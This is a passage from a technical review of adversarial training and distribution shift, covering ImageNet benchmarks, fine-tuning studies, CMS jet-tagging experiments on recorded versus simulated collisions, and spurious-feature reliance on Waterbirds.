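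The best budget depended on the size of the network. With AdvProp, the smallest EfficientNet reached 77.6 percent on ImageNet at a budget of 1/255 and 77.1 percent at 4/255, while B7 did slightly better at the larger budget. Ordinary adversarial training lowered ImageNet accuracy by 1.4 to 3.2 points on four ResNets of different depths, including the deepest, while AdvProp raised it by 0.4 to 0.8 points.

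AdvProp's success is also evidence against the idea that perturbed images resemble deployment data. During training, the method treats perturbed images as a separate kind of image, with their own normalization statistics. It then processes the photographs in ImageNet-A with the statistics of clean images. The perturbations seem to help the shared layers learn more useful features.

This benefit requires more computation. With five attack steps, each batch needs about seven forward and backward passes through the network, compared with one in standard training. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that when AdvProp was limited to 15 passes over the data, to match the computation used in standard training, its accuracy fell severely, to 66.8 percent. The paper proposes a version that needs less computation and aims to keep the benefits.

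### Perturbations at several scales

Pyramid adversarial training, which Herrmann and colleagues introduced in 2022, changes the perturbation set instead of the normalization. The perturbation is a sum of patterns at different scales:

δ = Σₛ mₛ · δₛ

At a coarse scale, one number changes a whole block of pixels, while at the finest scale each pixel has its own number. The multipliers mₛ limit the strength of the changes at each scale. For example, dividing a 224 × 224 colour image into blocks of 32 × 32 pixels gives a coarse pattern with 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 numbers, compared with 150,528 for a pattern that changes every pixel separately. Coarse patterns can imitate uneven lighting or a colour cast, which a small per-pixel budget largely rules out.

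The original method computes a new perturbation for each image. *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance* (2023) uses one shared perturbation for all images and updates it with gradients that training already computes. The tests used vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and relate them to one another. In one setting, accuracy rose by 0.62 points with separate perturbations and by 1.97 points with a shared one, which also cut training time from 36.5 to 26.6 hours. In another setting, where standard training already reached about 79.8 percent accuracy, the shared perturbation added only 0.3 to 0.4 points.

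A shared pattern cannot be the worst case for every image, so the larger gain suggests that an exact worst-case search is unnecessary here. A shared pattern is also closer to a real camera fault, which affects every photograph in the same way. However, these gains are in ordinary accuracy on unshifted images. Such gains would normally improve accuracy somewhat on new photographs, but they are not evidence of effective robustness.

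### Whether resistance to attack survives a shift

A network can face adversarial attacks and distribution shift at the same time. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, tested 706 models, nearly all of them adversarially trained, on perturbed versions of shifted images. Their 23 dataset shifts were the 15 standard corruptions and eight natural shifts, four each for CIFAR10 and ImageNet. They also tested the models on unshifted images with six kinds of attack that most of the models had not been trained on, including larger perturbations, colour changes and small distortions of shape.

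Resistance to attack fell sharply in both tests. The table gives the average loss of accuracy under attack, in points.

| Training data and attack norm | Loss on shifted images | Loss under unfamiliar attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, L∞ | 18 | 18 |
| CIFAR10, L2 | 20 | 42 |
| ImageNet, L∞ | 27 | 22 |

Li, Wang and colleagues found that for most dataset shifts, accuracy under attack on the original images closely predicted accuracy under attack on the shifted ones. In their main comparison, the most robust CIFAR10 model fell from 70.7 percent to an average of 40.1 percent across both tests, and the least robust fell from 43.3 to 25.0. They describe this as diminishing returns because the more robust model lost more points, but the two models kept almost the same share of their robustness, 57 and 58 percent.

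Extending the fitted lines gives a rough limit for current methods. Even a model that resisted every attack on the original ImageNet photographs would be expected to reach only 43 percent robustness on shifted ones. On foggy photographs, robustness rose by only about one point for every 10 points gained on the originals. No existing model is close to perfect robustness, so the 43 percent estimate assumes that the trend stays linear far beyond the data.

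Resistance to attacks with an L2 or L∞ budget also poorly predicted resistance to some other attacks. For CIFAR10 models trained with an L∞ budget, this resistance had a correlation close to zero with resistance to small distortions of shape. If adversarial training does not reliably protect a model from a different kind of attack, there is little reason to expect it to protect against an arbitrary natural shift.

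### Whether it raises ordinary accuracy under a shift

*OODRobustBench* also measures accuracy on unperturbed shifted images, which developers need to know even if they are not worried about attackers. Across the CIFAR10 models, accuracy under attack on the original images had no clear relation to ordinary accuracy on the shifted ones. For ImageNet, the relation was weak. Some of the CIFAR10 models had unusual combinations of high accuracy and low robustness, which may have hidden a relation among better-trained ones.

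The next table compares four CIFAR10 models, with figures in percent. The shifted figures weight corruptions and natural shifts equally. PLAT is a method from Kireev and colleagues, and CARD-Deck is another leading method for corrupted images.

| Training and network | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, shifted | Under attack, original | Under attack, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ (ResNet-18) | 83.4 | 64.6 | 49.4 | 30.2 |
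| Attacks on colour (ResNet-50) | 93.4 | 78.0 | 8.5 | 3.4 |
| PLAT (ResNet-18) | 94.7 | 80.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| CARD-Deck (WRN-18-2) | 96.5 | 83.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

With the same network design, PLAT was almost 16 points more accurate than PGD training on shifted images, although it had practically no resistance to attack. A network can therefore handle these shifts without being able to withstand the attack, as the birdsong experiment also showed. Training against colour changes also gave high accuracy on shifted images, but it used a larger network, which may be part of the reason.

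The benchmark by Li, Wang and colleagues can't show whether adversarial training is better or worse than standard training. It adapts Taori and colleagues' measure of effective robustness, but apparently fits the expected accuracy to adversarially trained models. A positive score therefore means that a model does better under a shift than other adversarially trained models with the same accuracy, not that it does better than a standard model.

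Their results help a developer who needs an adversarially trained model for security and also expects new kinds of images. On ImageNet, an adversarially trained ResNet-152 was 70.9 percent accurate on the original photographs and 34.4 percent on shifted ones. A vision transformer trained in the same project scored 72.8 and 39.9 percent, which is 1.9 points higher on the original photographs and 5.5 points higher on the shifted ones. On CIFAR10, adding real images to adversarial training raised shifted accuracy from 67.0 to 73.2 percent, but ordinary accuracy rose almost as much, from 85.3 to 91.1 percent.

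### Fine-tuned models

Many developers now fine-tune a model already trained on a large collection of images, continuing to train it on a smaller dataset for their own task. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) followed 231 models through this process. They started from a vision transformer trained on 14 million images and compared seven ways of fine-tuning it. None of these methods used adversarial training, so the study concerns whether resistance to attack and accuracy under shift rise and fall together.

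Accuracy under attack and accuracy on new image styles changed differently during training. On Caltech256, a set of photographs in 256 classes, several methods reached about 90 percent accuracy within 1,000 training steps. Accuracy under a PGD attack with a budget of 1/255 rose to about 25 percent near step 400, then fell to about 10 percent. In separate tests on DomainNet, which shows the same classes in several styles, including photographs, clip art and quick drawings, the researchers fine-tuned on one style and tested on the others. Accuracy on the other styles rose early and then levelled off, without the marked decline seen under attack.

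The methods also ranked differently on the two measures. Updating all the weights gave the highest average accuracy on unfamiliar styles, 73 percent, but its trade-off between accuracy and resistance to attack was below average on all five datasets used to measure it. Training only the final layer did poorly on both measures. The comparison would be stronger if the researchers had measured both kinds of robustness on the same datasets.

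They explain the loss of resistance with a simple model in which a classifier combines many weak cues. If n independent cues each have a standard deviation of 1, the classifier reaches 99 percent accuracy when the average of each cue differs from zero by

η = 2.33/√n

in the direction of the correct label. With 10,000 cues, η is only 0.023. An attack that moves every cue by 0.023 in the wrong direction reduces accuracy to 50 percent. Independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1, which are about 43 times as large, mostly cancel and leave accuracy at 95 percent. Fine-tuning can therefore make a model much easier to attack by adding weak cues, while natural shifts that disturb the cues independently do little damage.

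Image-text models such as CLIP are another common starting point for fine-tuning. Their training images are usually more varied than ImageNet, and in Taori and colleagues' tests, more varied training data was the only thing that helped with several natural shifts. A developer who expects new photographs rather than attacks would probably do better to start with such a model than with an ImageNet network trained to resist PGD. The fine-tuning study used a transformer trained only on images and their labels, so it is unclear whether the same pattern holds for image-text models.

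## Whether adversarial training helps when moving from simulated to recorded particle collisions

Particle physics offers an unusually direct test of adversarial training. Physicists train taggers on simulated jets and then use them on recorded ones, so there is always a real shift between training and deployment data. They have to measure that shift before they can use a tagger, so the data for a comparison already exist.

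Recorded jets have no labels, but physicists can select events in which most jets have a known flavour, meaning the type of quark or gluon that started them. They divide the share of those jets that the tagger accepts in recorded events by the share it accepts in simulated ones, and call the ratio a scale factor. If a tagger accepts 80 percent of b jets (jets from bottom quarks) in simulation and 72 percent in recorded data, the scale factor is 72/80 = 0.9, and physicists multiply the simulated number of accepted b jets by 0.9. This makes the prediction right on average, but it does not recover the b jets that the tagger missed, and the uncertainty of the scale factor adds to the uncertainty of the final measurement.

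### Attacks within the usual disagreement

Stein and colleagues first tried adversarial training on simulated jets alone. Their tagger takes 184 inputs, including measurements of individual particle tracks, and classifies a jet as bottom, charm or light (from a lighter quark or a gluon). During training, FGSM perturbed every jet, moving its inputs by 0.01 standard deviations (ε = 0.01).

For testing, they raised ε to as much as 0.05 but let no value change by more than 25 percent, and they did not perturb whole-number inputs such as the number of tracks. The histograms of the perturbed inputs stayed within the 10 to 20 percent disagreement that physicists typically find between simulated and recorded data, so the usual checks could miss such a change, as Nachman and Shimmin had warned. The perturbation still cut a standard tagger's AUC for separating bottom from light jets from 0.946 to 0.883.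 At a threshold that accepts 1 percent of light jets, the share of b jets accepted fell from 73 to 60 percent, which would mean a scale factor of 0.82.

Adversarial training reduced the damage from attacks and barely lowered performance on unperturbed jets, where the AUC for separating charm from light jets was 0.759 after standard training and 0.757 after adversarial training. Under attack, performance on this task fell by 21 percent for the standard tagger and by 8.2 percent for the adversarially trained one. Stein and colleagues computed a separate attack against each tagger, so this test is stricter than the one used for the CONSERVAttack defences.

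The standard tagger also got worse on perturbed jets as it improved on unperturbed ones during training. The adversarially trained tagger lost much less robustness as it improved.

The study used no detector data, so it could not test Stein and colleagues' assumption that FGSM replicates the real mismodelling.

### The CMS test on recorded collisions

The CMS experiment then ran the missing test on DeepJet, its main tagger for data from 2015 to 2018, and *Adversarial training for b-tagging algorithms in CMS* (Stein, 2022) reported the results. DeepJet has 613 inputs: 15 for the jet as a whole, 16 for each of up to 25 charged particles, 6 for each of up to 25 neutral particles, and 12 for each of up to four points where a heavier particle decayed. FGSM again used ε = 0.01, scaled to the spread of each feature, and left whole numbers and empty slots unchanged.

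The table gives the AUC in simulation for three scores that each separate one flavour from another. The attack used the same ε and changed no value by more than 20 percent.

| Score | Standard, unperturbed | Adversarial, unperturbed | Standard, attacked | Adversarial, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom or light | 0.963 | 0.960 | 0.886 | 0.926 |
| Charm or bottom | 0.897 | 0.884 | 0.722 | 0.817 |
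| Charm or light | 0.774 | 0.763 | 0.577 | 0.649 |

Adversarial training lowered AUC on unperturbed jets by up to 0.013, a larger drop than in the earlier study. The attack was also more damaging, as one would expect with 613 inputs.

CMS then ran both taggers, without any attack, on collisions recorded in 2017 and on simulated ones. It used three selections. Events with two muons from a Z boson supplied mostly light jets. Events with a W boson and a jet containing a muon supplied mostly charm jets, and similar events with additional jets supplied mostly b jets. For each selection, CMS compared the histogram of each score in recorded data, P, with the simulated histogram, Q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

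JS(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For the first term, it is the sum over bins of P · log(P/M), and for the second, it is the same sum with the other histogram in place of P. Identical histograms have a divergence of zero. Suppose a simulated histogram has 70 percent of the jets in one bin and 30 percent in the other. If the recorded histogram has 60 and 40 percent, the divergence is 0.0055. If it has 65 and 35 percent, the difference is halved, but the divergence falls to a quarter of its value, 0.0014.

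The next table gives CMS's divergences, multiplied by 1,000.

| Selection | Score | Standard training | Adversarial training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light jets | Bottom or light | 0.358 | 0.063 | −82% |
| Light jets | Charm or bottom | 0.353 | 0.058 | −84% |
| Light jets | Charm or light | 0.947 | 0.466 | −51% |
| Charm jets | Bottom or light | 2.632 | 1.887 | −28% |
| Charm jets | Charm or bottom | 2.350 | 3.074 | +31% |
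| Charm jets | Charm or light | 2.263 | 1.766 | −22% |
| Bottom jets | Bottom or light | 3.506 | 3.329 | −5% |
| Bottom jets | Charm or bottom | 2.528 | 3.005 | +19% |
| Bottom jets | Charm or light | 4.820 | 2.924 | −39% |

Agreement improved in seven of the nine cases. The divergence grows roughly with the square of the difference between the histograms, so a percentage change in divergence corresponds to a smaller percentage change in the difference itself. When the divergence fell by 84 percent, the difference shrank by about 60 percent, and when it fell by 5 percent, the difference shrank by only about 2.5 percent.

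Improvement in seven of nine comparisons is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If each comparison were a coin toss, at least seven would improve 9 percent of the time. The three scores for each type of jet are also not independent, because they come from the same network outputs. The best evidence is for light jets, where all three divergences fell by half or more.

### Agreement and accuracy

A tagger can behave similarly in simulation and in recorded data without being accurate. For example, a tagger that gave every jet the same score would behave identically in both but be useless. DeepJet stayed far from this extreme, since its AUC in simulation fell only slightly. Losing AUC also did not always improve agreement. The score that separates charm from bottom lost the most AUC, and it was the one score whose agreement got worse for both charm and bottom jets.

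Simulated and recorded data can also agree poorly because a tagger does better on the recorded data. Suppose a standard tagger accepts 70 percent of charm jets in simulation and 66 percent in recorded data, while an adversarially trained one accepts 68 and 74 percent. The gap widens from 4 points to 6, but the second tagger finds more of the charm jets in recorded data. Stein gives this explanation for the charm selection. The ratio of recorded to simulated jets fell towards high charm scores after standard training but rose after adversarial training, so the adversarially trained tagger did better on recorded charm jets than on simulated ones.

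The explanation is plausible, but it does not establish that adversarial training made the tagger more accurate on recorded data. Stein compares each tagger's results on recorded jets with its results on simulated jets, and the adversarially trained tagger had a lower AUC in simulation. A tagger that gave higher charm scores to recorded jets of every flavour would also look better on the charm selection. Agreement between recorded and simulated jets on the same score also worsened for b jets, and Stein offers no similar explanation for that.

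CMS suspects that the perturbation budget, ε, was the problem. It used the same ε for all flavours, which worked almost perfectly for light jets but was close to over-correcting for charm. Stein proposes a separate ε for each flavour. That would probably improve agreement, but tuning them requires recorded data, as choosing the budget did for birdsong and corrupted images.

Stein (2023), in *A modern framework for jet tagger development*, repeated the comparison using Particle Transformer, a newer network that relates the particles in a jet in pairs. The standard and adversarially trained versions had similar AUCs in simulation. On a light-jet selection from 2017, all three scores agreed much better with simulation for the adversarially trained version. An uncertainty band wide enough to cover the standard version's disagreement would also cover nearly all of the adversarially trained version's,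 but the reverse is not true.

The uncertainty band would have to include errors in the simulation, but the comparison counted only statistical uncertainty. It also covered only light jets, for which DeepJet had already improved the most. The result therefore makes the finding for light jets more credible but adds no evidence about charm and bottom jets.

### Training on one simulator and testing on another

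Researchers can use a second simulator in place of recorded data and measure accuracy directly, because its jets (sprays of particles) have labels. *Enhancing generalization in high-energy physics using white-box adversarial attacks* (Rothen, Klein and colleagues, 2025) uses Pythia and Herwig, two programs that simulate how a quark or gluon turns into a jet. The programs make different approximations, and Herwig's jets in this study typically contained more particles and had a somewhat different spread of masses.

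The task was to separate jets from Higgs bosons that decay into two bottom quarks from ordinary jets. The network was small, with 602 inputs and three hidden layers. After standard training on Pythia, it had an AUC of 0.953 on Herwig jets, while a network trained on Herwig itself reached 0.974. Rothen and colleagues express the benefit of each method as the share of this gap that it closes:

share closed = (AUC with the method − AUC with standard training) / (AUC after training on the target − AUC with standard training)

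They compared FGSM and PGD with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which perturbs the network's weights instead of its inputs. At each step, SAM moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. The table gives averages over five training runs.

| Training method | AUC, Pythia to Herwig | Share of gap closed | AUC, Herwig to Pythia | Share of gap closed |
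|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.953 | 0 | 0.965 | 0 |
| FGSM | 0.957 | 0.21 | 0.971 | 0.44 |
| PGD | 0.962 | 0.46 | 0.975 | 0.76 |
| SAM | 0.962 | 0.44 | 0.968 | 0.20 |
| Standard, on the target simulator | 0.974 | 1 | 0.978 | 1 |

The benefits were smaller at a fixed threshold. With the threshold set to accept 85 percent of Higgs jets, the standard network trained on Pythia accepted one in 11.3 ordinary Herwig jets. FGSM training improved this only to one in 11.5, closing 3 percent of the gap, while PGD training improved it to one in 13.8, closing 25 percent. With training on Herwig and testing on Pythia, FGSM closed 27 percent of the gap and PGD closed 62 percent.

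Rothen and colleagues chose the size of the perturbations using only the simulator they trained on. This makes the test fairer than many others, because a developer with no deployment data could have made the same choice. However, it is still a test between two simulations. The difference between Pythia and Herwig shows how much the approximations matter, but real jets may differ from both in the same way. The researchers call for a test on recorded data.

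### Imitation or a smoother model

FGSM may produce these gains by imitating the errors in the simulation, as Stein and colleagues assumed. It may instead make the tagger less sensitive to small changes of any kind, in which case the direction of the real errors hardly matters.

SAM is evidence for the second explanation. It never changes a jet, so it cannot imitate a difference between simulated jets, yet it closed about as much of the gap from Pythia to Herwig as PGD did. FGSM and PGD also imitate that gap poorly, since small changes to a jet's existing particles do not add new ones.

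In control experiments, CMS tested the 184-input tagger against random Gaussian noise, an upward shift of all inputs, a downward shift of all inputs, and FGSM perturbations computed against a different network. The adversarially trained tagger was more robust than the standard one to all four. Noise and uniform shifts do not follow the gradient, so the benefit extends beyond the attack used in training. However, all of these tests used simulated jets, and a real fault seldom shifts every input the same way.

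Stein and colleagues had already seen signs in the attacks that adversarial training made the model smoother. One of the most useful inputs is the signed impact parameter, which describes how far a track passes from the collision point. Tracks in b jets tend to have positive values because the particles that produced them travelled some distance before decaying. Against the standard tagger, FGSM pushed light jets towards positive values and b jets towards negative ones, the reverse of the real pattern. Against the adversarially trained tagger, it moved jets in both directions about equally, seemingly at random. This is what one would expect if the loss were nearly flat, so that no direction increased it much more than another.

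In a 2023 follow-up, Stein examined the loss directly by making 250,000 copies of one simulated jet, varying its momentum and its angle to the beam by up to half a standard deviation. The standard tagger's loss was lower overall but changed with both features. The adversarially trained tagger's loss was flatter and did not depend on the angle. This result is consistent with the explanation, but it covers only one jet and two features that do little to separate the flavours.

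Rothen and colleagues measured two kinds of smoothness, using the greatest curvature of the loss as the inputs change and as the weights change. The table gives their figures for Higgs jets in networks trained and tested on Pythia. Lower values mean a flatter loss.

| Training method | Curvature in the inputs | Curvature in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.84 | 0.31 |
| FGSM | 0.17 | 0.80 |
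| PGD | 0.056 | 0.72 |
| SAM | 0.82 | 0.11 |

PGD made the loss much flatter in the inputs but sharper in the weights, and SAM did nearly the reverse. Both narrowed the gap between simulators, so neither kind of flatness is necessary for a gain. Flatness in the inputs also does not predict the size of the gain, because PGD and SAM did equally well when moving from Pythia to Herwig despite a fifteenfold difference in curvature.

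FGSM and PGD made the network's decisions depend more on jet mass, while SAM did not. Higgs jets and ordinary jets differ more in mass in Pythia than in Herwig, so a network that relies on mass has an advantage when the test jets come from Pythia. Rothen and colleagues give this as a partial explanation for why FGSM and PGD did better when moving from Herwig to Pythia than from Pythia to Herwig. This advantage is luck, because a developer without the target data could not have known that mass would be more useful there.

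On balance, the evidence favours the view that adversarial training helps by making the tagger less sensitive to changes in its inputs, rather than by imitating real mismodelling. Bechtle and colleagues' test on recorded collisions also suggests that real mismodelling does not resemble adversarial perturbations. The CMS test did not include a third tagger trained on random noise. Training on noise worked as well as adversarial training against many image corruptions, and if it also produced the same agreement with recorded jets, there would be no need to use the gradient to choose perturbations.

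### When simulators disagree about the physics

In Rothen and colleagues' study, networks trained and tested on the same simulator did about equally well on either one, with AUCs of 0.978 and 0.974. Most of the drop in performance between simulators therefore came from training on the wrong one, and better training could recover it, though this is not always the case.

In *Performance versus Resilience in Modern Quark-Gluon Tagging*, Butter, Dillon and colleagues (2022) trained a tagger to separate quark jets from gluon jets, using the simulators Pythia, Herwig and Sherpa. The table gives the AUC for each combination.

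| Tested on | Trained on Pythia | Trained on Sherpa | Trained on Herwig |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.900 | 0.893 | 0.886 |
| Sherpa | 0.856 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Herwig | 0.804 | 0.820 | 0.833 |

The score of the tagger trained on Pythia fell by 0.096 when it was tested on Herwig jets. A tagger trained on Herwig scored only 0.833 on the same test, so training on Herwig would recover just 0.029, or 30 percent of the drop. The rest occurs because Herwig's quark and gluon jets are harder to tell apart. The simulators agree fairly well on how many particles a quark jet contains, but gluon jets most often have about 40 particles in Herwig and 45 to 50 in Pythia, which makes Herwig's gluon jets more like quark jets.

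Butter and colleagues warn that a tagger built to work without using the number of particles would behave more consistently across simulators but perform much worse, because it would lose its most useful feature. They also think adversarial approaches are unlikely to cover the full range of uncertainty in the theory. However, they mainly criticize a technique that is different from adversarial training despite its similar name, in which a second network is trained to infer a source of uncertainty from the tagger's output and the tagger is trained to prevent this.

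The criticism also applies to FGSM, perhaps more strongly, because its perturbations do not change the number of particles, the quantity that differs most between the simulators.

Replying in the study of the loss surface, Stein accepts that adversarial methods can hardly deal with differences between simulators. She aims instead at errors that a generally less sensitive model would withstand, and suggests that these may be the main errors in the selections where CMS saw better agreement. She is sensible to narrow the claim, but it remains a conjecture because the CMS comparison did not separate errors in the detector model from errors in the theory.

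Rothen and colleagues' later results suggest that the concession goes a little too far. Adversarial training closed part of the gap between Pythia and Herwig, which differ in their theoretical approximations. The remaining gap is consistent with Butter and colleagues' doubt about covering the full range.

Butter and colleagues propose training a tagger on data interpolated between Pythia and Herwig, then using a calibration dataset to find the best point between the two. Like the learned perturbation sets for images, this method uses differences that experts have reason to expect instead of arbitrary small changes, and it needs some target data.

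### The attack behind CMS's current taggers

CMS has since built adversarial training into two taggers based on Particle Transformer, RobustParT and UParT (Unified Particle Transformer). Neither uses FGSM. In a doctoral thesis on these taggers, *Deep Learning for Jet Algorithm*, De Moor (2024) explains that FGSM training lowered DeepJet's performance on unperturbed jets and failed altogether on Particle Transformer, a larger network. The failure was due to catastrophic overfitting, in which a model learns to withstand a one-step attack but loses robustness to other attacks. Particle Transformer's accuracy on unperturbed jets also collapsed. Stein's 2023 comparison, which used different training software and older simulated data, did not have this problem, so the failure may depend on the details of training.

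De Moor also objects that FGSM moves every input by the same ε, which makes sense for the pixels of an image but not for a mixture of angles, distances and energies. RobustParT uses the normed gradient method (NGM), which keeps the relative sizes of the entries in the gradient and scales each by the spread of the feature:

x'ᵢ = xᵢ + ε · σᵢ · gᵢ / ‖g‖₂

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the inputs, gᵢ is its entry for feature i, and σᵢ is that feature's standard deviation over the central 90 percent of its values. UParT uses the rectified version, R-NGM, which leaves out σᵢ:

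x' = x + ε · g / ‖g‖₂

Every R-NGM perturbation therefore has an L2 length of exactly ε, and the features that affect the loss most move furthest. For the classifier with weights (2, −1) and the input (0.5, 0.2), the loss gradient points in the direction (−2, 1). With ε = 0.1, R-NGM moves the input to about (0.41, 0.24), which lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.58. FGSM lowers it to 0.5.

A CMS presentation, *UParT* (Sarkar, 2024), gives a different formula for R-NGM, in which the perturbation is ε times the absolute value of the gradient, with no division by the gradient's length. Taken literally, this could not work as an attack, because it would only raise features. In the example, it would raise the first feature twice as much as the second and so increase the score, which strengthens the classifier's correct prediction. De Moor's formula matches the description of the method and is almost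 certainly the right one.

De Moor trains on unperturbed jets in half of the steps. In the other half, the loss is

L(θ, x', y) + D(predictions on x ‖ predictions on x')

The first term rewards correct labels for perturbed jets, and the second penalizes changes in the tagger's predictions when the input is perturbed. De Moor chose the largest ε that did not reduce performance on unperturbed simulated jets, which was 0.002 in his main comparison and 0.001 for UParT. He therefore based the perturbation budget on performance in simulation, not on the size of any known mismodelling. He acknowledges that this may be too cautious and that a budget matched to the real errors might work better.

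### What CMS has tested

De Moor provides the cleanest evidence on the new attacks by comparing three versions of one Particle Transformer trained on the same data, one with standard training, one with NGM and one with R-NGM. All three performed equally well on unperturbed simulated jets. Both adversarially trained versions did better than the standard one under FGSM, NGM and R-NGM attacks, and the R-NGM version was the most robust overall.

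A network can appear robust because its gradients have become useless to an attacker, a problem called gradient masking. De Moor checked for this by computing perturbations against the standard version and applying them to the other two versions. Both withstood these perturbations even better than attacks aimed at them directly. The average gradient for charged particles was also about a tenth as large after R-NGM training (0.0059 compared with 0.0588). Adversarial training therefore made the tagger less sensitive, as the smoothing explanation requires.

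Sarkar's presentation shows that R-NGM training makes UParT more robust in simulated proton and lead collisions, but the test again used an attack rather than recorded collisions. Sarkar (2024), in *Run 3 performance and advances in heavy-flavor jet tagging in CMS*, compares recorded with simulated jets and gives scale factors, but for ParticleNet, an older tagger that CMS describes without mentioning adversarial training. In a later overview, *Machine learning in online and offline reconstruction and identification with CMS*, Sarkar (2025) credits adversarial training with making UParT more robust to mismodelling and reports the tagger's performance, but doesn't compare it with a version trained the standard way. The direct evidence from recorded jets is still the FGSM tests on DeepJet and Particle Transformer, which involved a different attack from the one used to train UParT.

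De Moor does not expect adversarial training to replace calibration. If a simulation gets particle formation badly wrong, real jets may contain different kinds of particles from simulated ones, and he writes that no adversarial attack can capture that difference.

### Why efficiencies do not settle the matter

CMS's taggers have improved a great deal over the years in which it adopted adversarial training, but the timing alone doesn't show that the method caused the improvement. The table, from the CMS Collaboration's *Flavour tagging performance of the updated Unified Particle Transformer algorithm* (2025), gives the percentage of b jets the taggers accept at three rates of mistakenly accepting other jets.

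| Tagger | Adversarial training | 10% mistakes | 1% mistakes | 0.01% mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepJet | No | 93.6 | 82.8 | 48.5 |
| RobustParT | Yes, NGM | 90.9 | 81.7 | 53.0 |
| ParticleNet | None described | 95.2 | 85.8 | 51.2 |
| UParT, version 1 | Yes, R-NGM | 95.1 | 85.4 | 56.5 |
| UParT, version 2 | Yes | 95.5 | 85.9 | 59.6 |

Any two rows differ in more than the training method. RobustParT accepts fewer b jets than DeepJet at the loosest threshold and more at the strictest, but the two are different kinds of network, so neither difference can be attributed to adversarial training alone. UParT also has more input features than the earlier taggers and is trained on additional tasks, such as recognizing strange-quark jets and estimating a jet's energy.

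Both versions of UParT use adversarial training, so adversarial training alone cannot explain the improvement from the first to the second. The second version has 5.7 million parameters, up from 2 million, and was trained on 70 million jets, up from 35 million, with a different optimizer. The CMS Collaboration found that efficiency rises strongly with both network size and the amount of training data.

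These efficiencies also come from simulated top-quark events, where there is no mismodelling. De Moor's comparison suggests that adversarial training makes no difference to performance on such events. If it helps on recorded data, scale factors should be closer to 1 and more b jets should be accepted. Measuring that benefit would require two versions of UParT that differ only in how CMS trained them.

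## When adversarial training increases or reduces reliance on misleading cues

A model that is less sensitive to small input changes can still depend on the wrong feature. Rothen and colleagues found that adversarial training with FGSM and PGD made their jet network rely more on jet mass, which helped more on one simulator than on the other. Adversarial training can also make an image classifier rely more on a spurious feature such as the background. Whether it does depends on the perturbation norm, how strongly the spurious feature correlates with the label, and how easy that feature is to detect compared with the core feature.

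### The Waterbirds dataset

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset called Waterbirds to study this problem. Each image combines a photographed bird with a separate background of land or water, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background matches the bird in about 95 percent of the 4,795 training images, and only 56 show a waterbird on land.

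After standard training, a network classified every training image correctly. Its accuracy was 97.3 percent on test images with the same mix of backgrounds, but only 60.0 percent on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

Replacing a lake with a forest changes most pixels by far more than the usual perturbation budgets allow, so the worst-case guarantee does not cover this shift. Adversarial training can therefore help or hurt only by changing which features the network learns.

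### Why an attack can favour the spurious feature

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, worked this out for a linear model that predicts a number y from features x with weights θ. If an attack has a budget of ε under the Lp norm, the worst squared error on an example is

(|y − θ·x| + ε‖θ‖_q)², where 1/p + 1/q = 1

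The second term is the damage the attack adds. It is proportional to the length of the weight vector under an L2 attack, the sum of the absolute weights under an L∞ attack, and the largest absolute weight under an L1 attack, which limits the sum of the absolute changes.

Suppose y equals a core feature x₁, and a spurious feature x₂ always equals x₁ in the training data. The weights (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) then fit the training data equally well, but they differ under attack.

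| Weights | Damage from L1 attack | Damage from L2 attack | Damage from L∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), core feature only | ε | ε | ε |
| (0.5, 0.5), both features | 0.5ε | 0.71ε | ε |

L1 and L2 training favour the second set of weights, because an attacker has to divide the budget between two features. If x₁ is 1 and x₂ is −1 in deployment, those weights predict 0 when the right answer is 1. L∞ training favours neither set, because an L∞ attack can move every feature by the full ε.

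If the spurious feature is larger, however, L∞ training would drop the core feature altogether. For example, when the spurious feature x₂ is always three times the core feature x₁, the weights (0, 1/3) also fit the training data perfectly, and an L∞ attack does only a third as much damage to them as to (1, 0).

Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with two core and three spurious features that were only partly correlated. As the perturbation budget grew, L1 and L2 training put a larger share of the squared weights on the spurious features. L∞ training did so only after the researchers scaled those features up. When they disrupted the correlation, models that used all the features lost more accuracy than models restricted to the core ones.

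The theory treats core and spurious features as separate inputs. This describes a bird and its background reasonably well, but fits less well when the misleading cue is the object's own colour.

### Tests on image classifiers

Moayeri and colleagues then compared 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks with networks of the same design that had standard training. The adversarially trained networks covered two ResNet sizes and two norms, with five perturbation budgets for each norm.

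Two of the tests add random noise to part of a photograph. If noise on the background hurts accuracy and noise on the object does not, the network must be using the background. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022) introduced a dataset for this, RIVAL10, in which people outlined the objects in photographs from ten broad classes. It measures relative foreground sensitivity as

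(a_bg − a_fg) / (2 · min(ā, 1 − ā))

where a_bg is accuracy with noise on the background, a_fg is accuracy with noise on the object, and ā is their average. The denominator is the largest gap possible for that average, which prevents a network from scoring low merely because it withstands noise well. For example, a network that is 70 percent accurate with a noisy background and 50 percent with a noisy object scores 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. A lower score means more reliance on the background.

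*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) applies a similar measure, relative core sensitivity, to all 1,000 ImageNet classes. For each class, paid workers looked at the five network features that best predicted it and judged whether each feature belonged to the object. They marked 630 of the 5,000 features as spurious, and 357 classes had at least one spurious feature. Adversarial training lowered the average relative core sensitivity of ResNets from 0.44 to 0.38.

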